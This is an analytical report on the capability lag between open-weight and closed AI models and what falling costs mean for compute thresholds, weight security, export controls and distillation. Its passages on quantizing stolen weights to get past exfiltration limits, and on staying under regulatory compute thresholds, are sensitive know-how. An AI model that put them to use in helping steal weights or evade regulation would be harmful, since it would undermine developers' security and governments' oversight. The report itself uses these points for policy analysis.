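GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has a different lag on each test. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested hacking skills, which it reports in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

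| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | About 4 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |

Developers don't improve every ability at the same rate, so a test that gives more weight to an open model's strengths shows a shorter lag. K3 is a more extreme case. Axios reports that it beat the leading closed models in front-end coding on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, so it had almost no lag there. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test of K3's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In that test, K3 didn't achieve the most serious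 kind of software exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

Lags are also sensitive to tiny differences in score, because the best score among closed models rises in steps. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 136.8 on the ECI in August 2025. That was just above o1-mini's score, so the first closed model to match it was o1, released less than eight months earlier. If gpt-oss-20b had scored 0.2 points lower, o1-mini would have matched it and the lag would have been nearly 11 months. The 90% interval for its score runs from 127.5 to 139.4. A lag for one model on one test is therefore very rough, and averages over many models or dates are more reliable.

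### Epoch AI's averages

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged the frontier by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead and found an average lag of three months since January 2023. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI updated the figure in May 2026 and found an average of four months since January.

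For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead of the leading model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

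That rule favors open models, because a model passes unless the data clearly show that it is worse, so uncertain scores make the lag shorter. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The gap in scores suggests a similar lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so closed developers needed about seven months to gain 8 points.

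The rule probably affects the three-month average for 2023 to 2025 even more. By the central scores in the September 2026 data, no open-weight model matched the March 2023 version of GPT-4 until Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a separate programming test, WeirdML, and also finds that open models took over a year to match GPT-4. The fall from 5–22 months to three months therefore came partly from a change of method.

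### Public and private tests

If developers of open models tune them to public benchmarks more than closed developers do, the lag looks shorter on those benchmarks than it is. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, and Edwards and Emberson give this as one of two reasons their estimate of the lag may be too low.

CAISI (2026) compared the two kinds of test directly. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, its open-weight V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which includes non-public tests and which CAISI had fixed before seeing any results, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

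| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (public mathematics contest) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (non-public programming tasks) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

Besides tuning, another possible explanation is that the public tests are easier. When every model scores over 90%, their scores can't differ much. CAISI also may not have tested the best open model. On the ECI, V4 Pro was 8.5 months behind, almost the same as in CAISI's result, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, was only five months behind.

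*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 forum post, reaches a similar conclusion from a larger comparison, covering nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open model doing so. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed in September 2024, and each counted as a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such measurements, the post estimates that open models currently lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

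The private figure may be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, and this access may have helped its models cross thresholds early. Few benchmarks test every model, so the analysis relies on judgements about which measurements to keep. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and people overruled some.

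Newly written tests avoid part of the problem, because nobody has had time to prepare for them. In one from 2026, models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models were about seven months behind on it, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The test has only 60 photographs, but its result lies between the public and private estimates. For general ability in the first half of 2026, a lag of six to nine months has better support than the headline figure of four.

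Sources disagree on whether the lag is growing. The forum analysis finds that it was shortest when R1 came out and has grown since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that the best closed model's lead over open models grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. AISI found the opposite for cyber tasks. K3 came out after all of these measurements, and its lag on the ECI is 4.4 months, shorter than GLM-5.2's 6.9.

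### Models that developers hold back

All these lags start at a closed model's release, but its developer may have had the model for months by then. Edwards and Emberson give this as the other reason their estimate may be too low, noting that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so counting from the announcement makes the lag about four months longer. The released version differed from the one OpenAI first showed, so the true difference may be a little smaller.

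Some strong models have no score. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, but the model isn't in Epoch AI's September list. Leaving such a model out of an index understates what closed developers can do and makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

Open developers also take time to publish a finished model, so only the difference between their delay and that of closed developers distorts the lag. The lag from release to release is the right measure of when the public can download a model as good as one now on sale. It is less suitable for estimating how long a developer's private lead lasts.

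### What fits on a home graphics card

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the home-computer lag at 6 to 12 months. The analysis assumed a single top gaming card with the weights stored at 4 bits. This allows up to 28 billion parameters on a 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion on a 32-gigabyte RTX 5090. Epoch AI fitted one line to the scores of the leading models over time and another to those of the best models that fit the card, then measured the average distance between the lines:

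| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| Arena ratings | 12.4 months |

The first three tests are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Arena, which rates models by people's votes, showed the longest lag, but small models were catching up, gaining 125 rating points a year while the leaders gained 80. The lag in ordinary use might be longer than measured, because of the benchmark tuning discussed earlier.

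The size limit also assumes short texts. Epoch AI set aside 6.6 gibibytes of memory for the cache, enough for about 8,000 tokens in a typical model. Reasoning models were already writing answers of 20,000 tokens on average, which would need about 15 gibibytes. On an RTX 5090, a cache that large lowers the limit from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion, though the drop is smaller for models that need less cache. Moving part of a model to ordinary memory or storing it in fewer bits raises the limit, but makes the model slower or reduces its quality.

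Epoch AI hasn't published a new edition of this analysis, but the ECI data allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, takes up 19 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits on an RTX 5090. It scored 145.0, and o3 had been the first model to exceed that score, almost exactly 12 months earlier. The 90% interval for Qwen's score gives a lag of 8 to 16 months. The data include few small models and omit a stronger one, Qwen3.6 27B. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists that model at 46 on the Intelligence Index, three points above the 35-billion-parameter model, with a file of only 15 gigabytes. The home-computer lag in spring 2026 was therefore probably a little under a year, near the top of the range from 2025.

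The leading open models have meanwhile become far too large for home computers. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at 4.5 bits each, they take up about 1.6 terabytes, or the memory of 50 RTX 5090s. A short lag between frontier and open models therefore mainly benefits companies, universities and governments that can rent or own machines with that much memory. Most individuals have to use a hosted copy or wait for a smaller model with similar capabilities.

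### Short and long tasks

AISI's cyber tests suggest that open models lag further behind on work with many steps. Its 70 short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Its main long test requires a model to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models and V4 Pro about five. On the long test, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind, and V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking.

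AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 fits the new range, but V4 Pro's lag on the long test was over seven months. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

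AISI warns that its results cover only cyber skills and don't support conclusions about other abilities. It also doesn't assume that open models will match the newest closed models as quickly as they matched earlier ones, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were such large advances. K3's results fit that caution, since it averaged step 17 of the network attack, well past GLM-5.2's 11, but the best closed models averaged 28.5.

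People who use hosted open models can afford long jobs. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On a home computer, speed is the larger problem. If a tenth of those tokens were new text and the rest were earlier text being reread, a graphics card writing 100 tokens a second would need 28 hours just to write the new text. A small model can therefore match an older leading model on a benchmark of short questions but may still be too slow at home for the long jobs the older model could do.

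### How others reproduced GPT-3

The lag was much longer for GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. Meta's OPT-175B, the first model of the same size and kind with available weights, came out 24 months later, and only for approved researchers. BLOOM, which anyone could download, followed in July 2022. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by engineering skill.

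The training run was difficult as well as expensive, and its cost can't explain the whole delay because several companies could easily have afforded it. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s for about two months, and hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Few people outside the largest companies had kept so many chips working together on one model.

OpenAI had also kept its training text private, so others had to assemble their own. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, published a large collection of text called the Pile at the end of 2020, and Meta later used parts of it for OPT. EleutherAI had the data and was willing to publish its models, but it could not get enough chips, and its largest model by early 2022 had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

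Much of the remaining delay comes from laboratories' unwillingness to publish. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. It did not disclose Gopher for another year and never released the weights. The public waited two years for a model comparable to GPT-3, although a well-funded laboratory could build one in seven months.

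By 2026 several Chinese companies had the chips, engineers and data to train leading models, and distillation from stronger models helped them catch up faster. They regularly published the weights, but the open-model lag still depends on their choice to do so. On 31 March 2026 Alibaba released a closed model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored higher on the ECI than any open-weight model then available. This made little difference to the lag, because Z.ai released the stronger GLM-5.1 with open weights a week later. If all of these companies stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow even if training kept getting cheaper.

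## What falling costs mean for keeping dangerous capabilities out of reach

Governments and developers try to keep some capabilities, such as expert help with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, away from people who would misuse them. They can supervise large training runs, guard or withhold weights, and restrict who can buy chips. All these measures rely on dangerous models being expensive to train, obtain or run, so falling costs weaken them.

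### Training-compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and aims to prevent catastrophes, such as a model contributing to 50 deaths or serious injuries or causing $1 billion in damage (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). At the earlier rate of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, reaching the EU threshold costs about $20 million and reaching California's costs about $200 million.

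Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, so more models exceed the European threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers build equally capable models while staying below the threshold. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, which did better in DeepSeek's own tests, took a third of it. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 added only about 5% to the GPU-hours.

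Whether regulators should raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to single out the most advanced models, they have to raise it as training budgets grow. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany asked for an increase in 2025 to reduce the burden on local companies. But a threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

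EU law mostly serves the first purpose. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say this level is expected to change. The Commission can adjust the threshold as algorithms or hardware improve, and can designate a model that falls below it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The law is therefore more flexible than its fixed threshold suggests, but only if the Commission uses its powers. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

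Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that thresholds are imperfect, because risk rises gradually while a threshold divides models into two groups, but defends them as a practical compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Compute is unusually easy to measure because developers can estimate it before training starts.

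### How the rules count modified and distilled models

The Commission counts most compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It counts every operation equally regardless of numerical precision, so a developer can't get below the threshold by training in 8-bit arithmetic. Mixture of experts, better data and better optimizers, however, do reduce the count.

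Counting reinforcement learning could put Reflection's Beam over the threshold. Its pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its main reinforcement-learning run used at least 1.7 times as many chip-hours. If the chips performed as many countable operations per hour in both stages, the total was at least 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error in estimates, so Beam could be on either side of the threshold.

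In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a model's developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs about $25 million. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will stay below this limit. The Commission set the limit because, in its view, the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

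But much smaller modifications can change a model a great deal. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's reasoning using at most 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.07% as much. The fine-tuned model scored 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The one-third rule is only an indicator, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. However, a company that relies on the indicator could conclude that it has no new duties.

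The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation. It counts the compute used to generate private training text, including text the developer discards, but this is usually small. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek kept from R1 took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Developers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly available text, because they may be unable to distinguish that text from the rest of the web. A distilled model can therefore benefit from a teacher that took a great deal of compute to train, while its own count stays low.

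SB 53's definition, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention a teacher's compute. Counting the teacher would close this gap, but it would also put a hobbyist's tiny student model in the same category as the huge model it learned from. Testing what the student can do would classify it better, although it would be more expensive than adding up operations.

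### When control through compute could fail

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) considers a much stricter policy, in which countries agree to ban training runs above a certain size and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed such an agreement. The ban would work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and any model trained below the limit is harmless.

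Better training methods make both conditions harder to maintain, because governments have to lower the limit and monitor smaller clusters as the methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which efficiency improves 3× a year, so a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. Developers could also split a run across many small clusters, although slow connections between the clusters make this harder.

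Barnett gives no date for when control would fail, and warns that there may be no clear sign beforehand. The clearest case of failure would be a dangerous model that someone could train on a single home graphics card. The table gives a rough idea of how long comparable reductions would take, starting from a capability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Compute that would be enough | Reduction needed | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 16× a year |
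|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10× | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 10²³ FLOP, the EU's usual minimum for a general-purpose model | 1,000× | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, one H100 running for a year | 8,000× | 8.2 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

The top row is a fairly safe assumption, because researchers have observed tenfold reductions. The bottom row assumes that progress continues at the same rate until one chip can do the work of thousands, which nobody has shown to be possible. It is better read as a warning that control could fail within a decade than as a forecast.

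One reply is that thresholds are meant to identify new dangers, not contain old ones. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the companies that spend the most, so supervising those companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Heim and Pilz accept that the capabilities will then spread, so their argument is compatible with Barnett's. A threshold that rises with the frontier can warn governments early, but it can't stop smaller developers from reaching the same capability later.

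The early warning also has gaps. Heim and Pilz note that specialised biology models may help with weapons development without needing much training compute. Developers can raise a model's capabilities by using more compute for each answer, which training thresholds don't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a threshold for inference compute would weaken in the same way, because the compute needed to get a given capability from a finished model falls too.

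### Stolen weights

Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Anyone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and every control that depends on that cost. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most important operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded that protecting weights against the strongest attackers would require years of additional investment.

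Quantization weakens one common defence, which is to limit how much data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to do this. With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, a trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight, or two terabytes, would take 20 days to copy out. If a thief first compressed it to 4.5 bits per weight, copying would take less than six days, and the model would lose little quality. The company therefore has to base the limit on the size of the smallest useful version of the model, not the version it runs.

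Secrecy is useful for less time when other developers catch up faster. If they can train an equivalent model within a year, good security delays the spread of its capabilities by at most a year. That delay still matters if the model is dangerous and nobody has prepared for it. Security also has to cover the training methods and data, since a competitor who steals those can train the next model more cheaply.

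### Why risk assessments age after release

Barnett classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and notes that no one yet knows how to prove that every copy of even an unreleased model has been deleted. A developer that finds a new risk after publishing the weights can only warn people and stop distributing its own copies.

Quantization, cheap fine-tuning and better software can make a released model easier to misuse, so a model that was safe at release may not be safe a year later.

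The European Commission allows for this in principle, since developers of systemic-risk models have to assess and reduce risks continuously, before and after release. Once a model is published, later assessments can still inform governments and defenders, and guide the decision on whether to publish the next one. But they can't undo a mistaken release, so the assessment beforehand has to leave a margin for future improvements.

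OpenAI tried to include part of that margin before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, but it still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its threshold for high risk. This is a much better test than checking whether the unmodified model refuses harmful requests, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. But the test covers only the methods OpenAI had in 2025.

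A developer could extend the test to a stronger model. Davidson and colleagues found that some improvements made after training help as much as increasing the training compute more than 20-fold. If a developer has a closed model trained by similar methods with 20 times the compute, and that model isn't dangerous even after fine-tuning, the smaller model probably has a reasonable safety margin. The test would be less reliable for improvements that help with only one dangerous skill.

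### Export controls and disputed distillation

The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Anthropic wants stricter controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the US tightened its rules. Anthropic believes tighter rules could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months.

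That range is plausible for an elevenfold difference. If Chinese developers' training compute stayed at one-eleventh of what the leaders had used, methods that improved efficiency 3× a year would make up the difference in about 26 months, or 12 months at 10× a year. This assumes that the largest training runs differ as much as the two countries' total compute, which is uncertain. Growth in China's compute would shorten the delay.

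Anthropic says Chinese companies have kept up partly by smuggling chips and renting restricted ones in other countries. It also accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models as training data. OpenAI and Google have condemned the same practice. Anthropic calls it industrial espionage and wants Congress to make clear that it is illegal.

DeepSeek says that the answers from OpenAI's models in V3's training data came from web pages and that it did not add them deliberately. That explanation covers only OpenAI's models and a 2024 training run, so it doesn't answer Anthropic's accusations about later models. Outsiders can't tell from the models' answers alone whether those accusations are true, because a model may imitate Claude after learning from text that other people posted online.

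How much distillation helped is also disputed. *2028* doesn't separate its effect from that of Chinese companies' own research. Distillation probably helped, given how much DeepSeek's own student models gained from R1's text, but Anthropic's claim that it gave these companies near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost is unproven. Anthropic also competes with them and would benefit from the restrictions it proposes.

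Chip controls alone are unlikely to prevent distillation. At $10 per million tokens, buying a dataset as large as the one DeepSeek made with R1 would cost $43,000. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on it takes about 1,400 H100-hours, or about a week on one eight-chip machine. Anthropic argues that a tighter limit on compute would still make distillation less effective. This argument is more plausible for very large student models, and for developers that follow distillation with long reinforcement-learning runs.

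### Whether limits on compute slow algorithmic progress

Some observers expect chip shortages to make Chinese developers more efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite hardware restrictions. V3 is only partial evidence for this view, because most of its savings came from mixture of experts, which also benefits companies with plenty of chips, and because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips.

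Anthropic replies that Chinese companies' innovations have not made up for their shortage of compute. In its view, better algorithms multiply the value of compute but can't replace it, and finding them takes many experiments. A company with more chips can therefore also improve its methods faster.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute and hardware used in the experiments that introduced 36 pretraining innovations, all of them used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost roughly $80 at the rate used above. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and so didn't require researchers to train whole models.

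Barnett found that limiting total compute to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The Muon optimizer, which came out of a contest on eight H100s, fits this conclusion.

The limits may slow progress more than the count suggests. The study leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method helps large models. It also excludes closed developers and counts every innovation equally, although some save far more compute than others. However, researchers facing a limit would probably run smaller experiments and look for methods that need less compute.

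The compute used to develop new methods is also rising, by 2.5× a year among innovations that needed a substantial amount. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. Anthropic's argument may therefore describe future research better than the research of the past decade. For now, limits on chips are more reliable at restricting the size of the models a country can train and the number it can run than at restricting the discovery of better methods.

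### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights argue that secrecy also has drawbacks. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made several of their arguments in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He thinks that a model becomes safer when many people inspect and test it, and that open models prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. He also expects that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to restrain malicious users. He thinks closed models offer less protection than they seem to, because rival states are good at stealing them.

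Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm people can do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They also value open models because they allow research that closed services don't permit. The work on GPTQ and QLoRA is an example.

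EU law exempts freely licensed models from certain documentation duties on the grounds that they support research and innovation and are already fairly transparent. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and developers of exempt models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

Falling costs strengthen the case for openness in one respect. If others will soon be able to train an equivalent model, withholding the weights prevents misuse only until then, while researchers lose access straight away. But an early release also leaves defenders less time. The argument about concentrated power has limits too, because someone with free weights still needs chips to run many copies. Whether Zuckerberg's argument about defence holds depends on the threat, since more computing power helps a company find flaws in its software but may not help a city respond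 to a new virus.

### Using the lag to prepare defences

Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread the critical period. They want leading developers to tell governments what their models can do, so that governments can prepare before others catch up. Developers can also use their strongest models to build defences against weaker ones.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, to selected partners instead of releasing it to everyone. It called the programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic says the developers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That is the company's own figure and covers only one browser. A fix also protects only people who install it, and many factories and hospitals run old software that they can't easily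 update.

On AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by about four to seven months. That is enough time to patch a browser, but probably not to replace old equipment across an industry. Defenders may have longer when the developer of a closed model delays its release, as Anthropic did, or when an open model needs expensive hardware. They have less time if someone steals the weights.

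In biology, even a long critical period may not be enough to prepare a defence. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, because better models don't guarantee a defence against a dangerous pathogen. For such capabilities, they recommend that governments prepare early to restrict access to compute in case they need to delay the spread. The restrictions must be in place before anyone publishes the weights, because afterwards attackers would need only enough compute to run the model.
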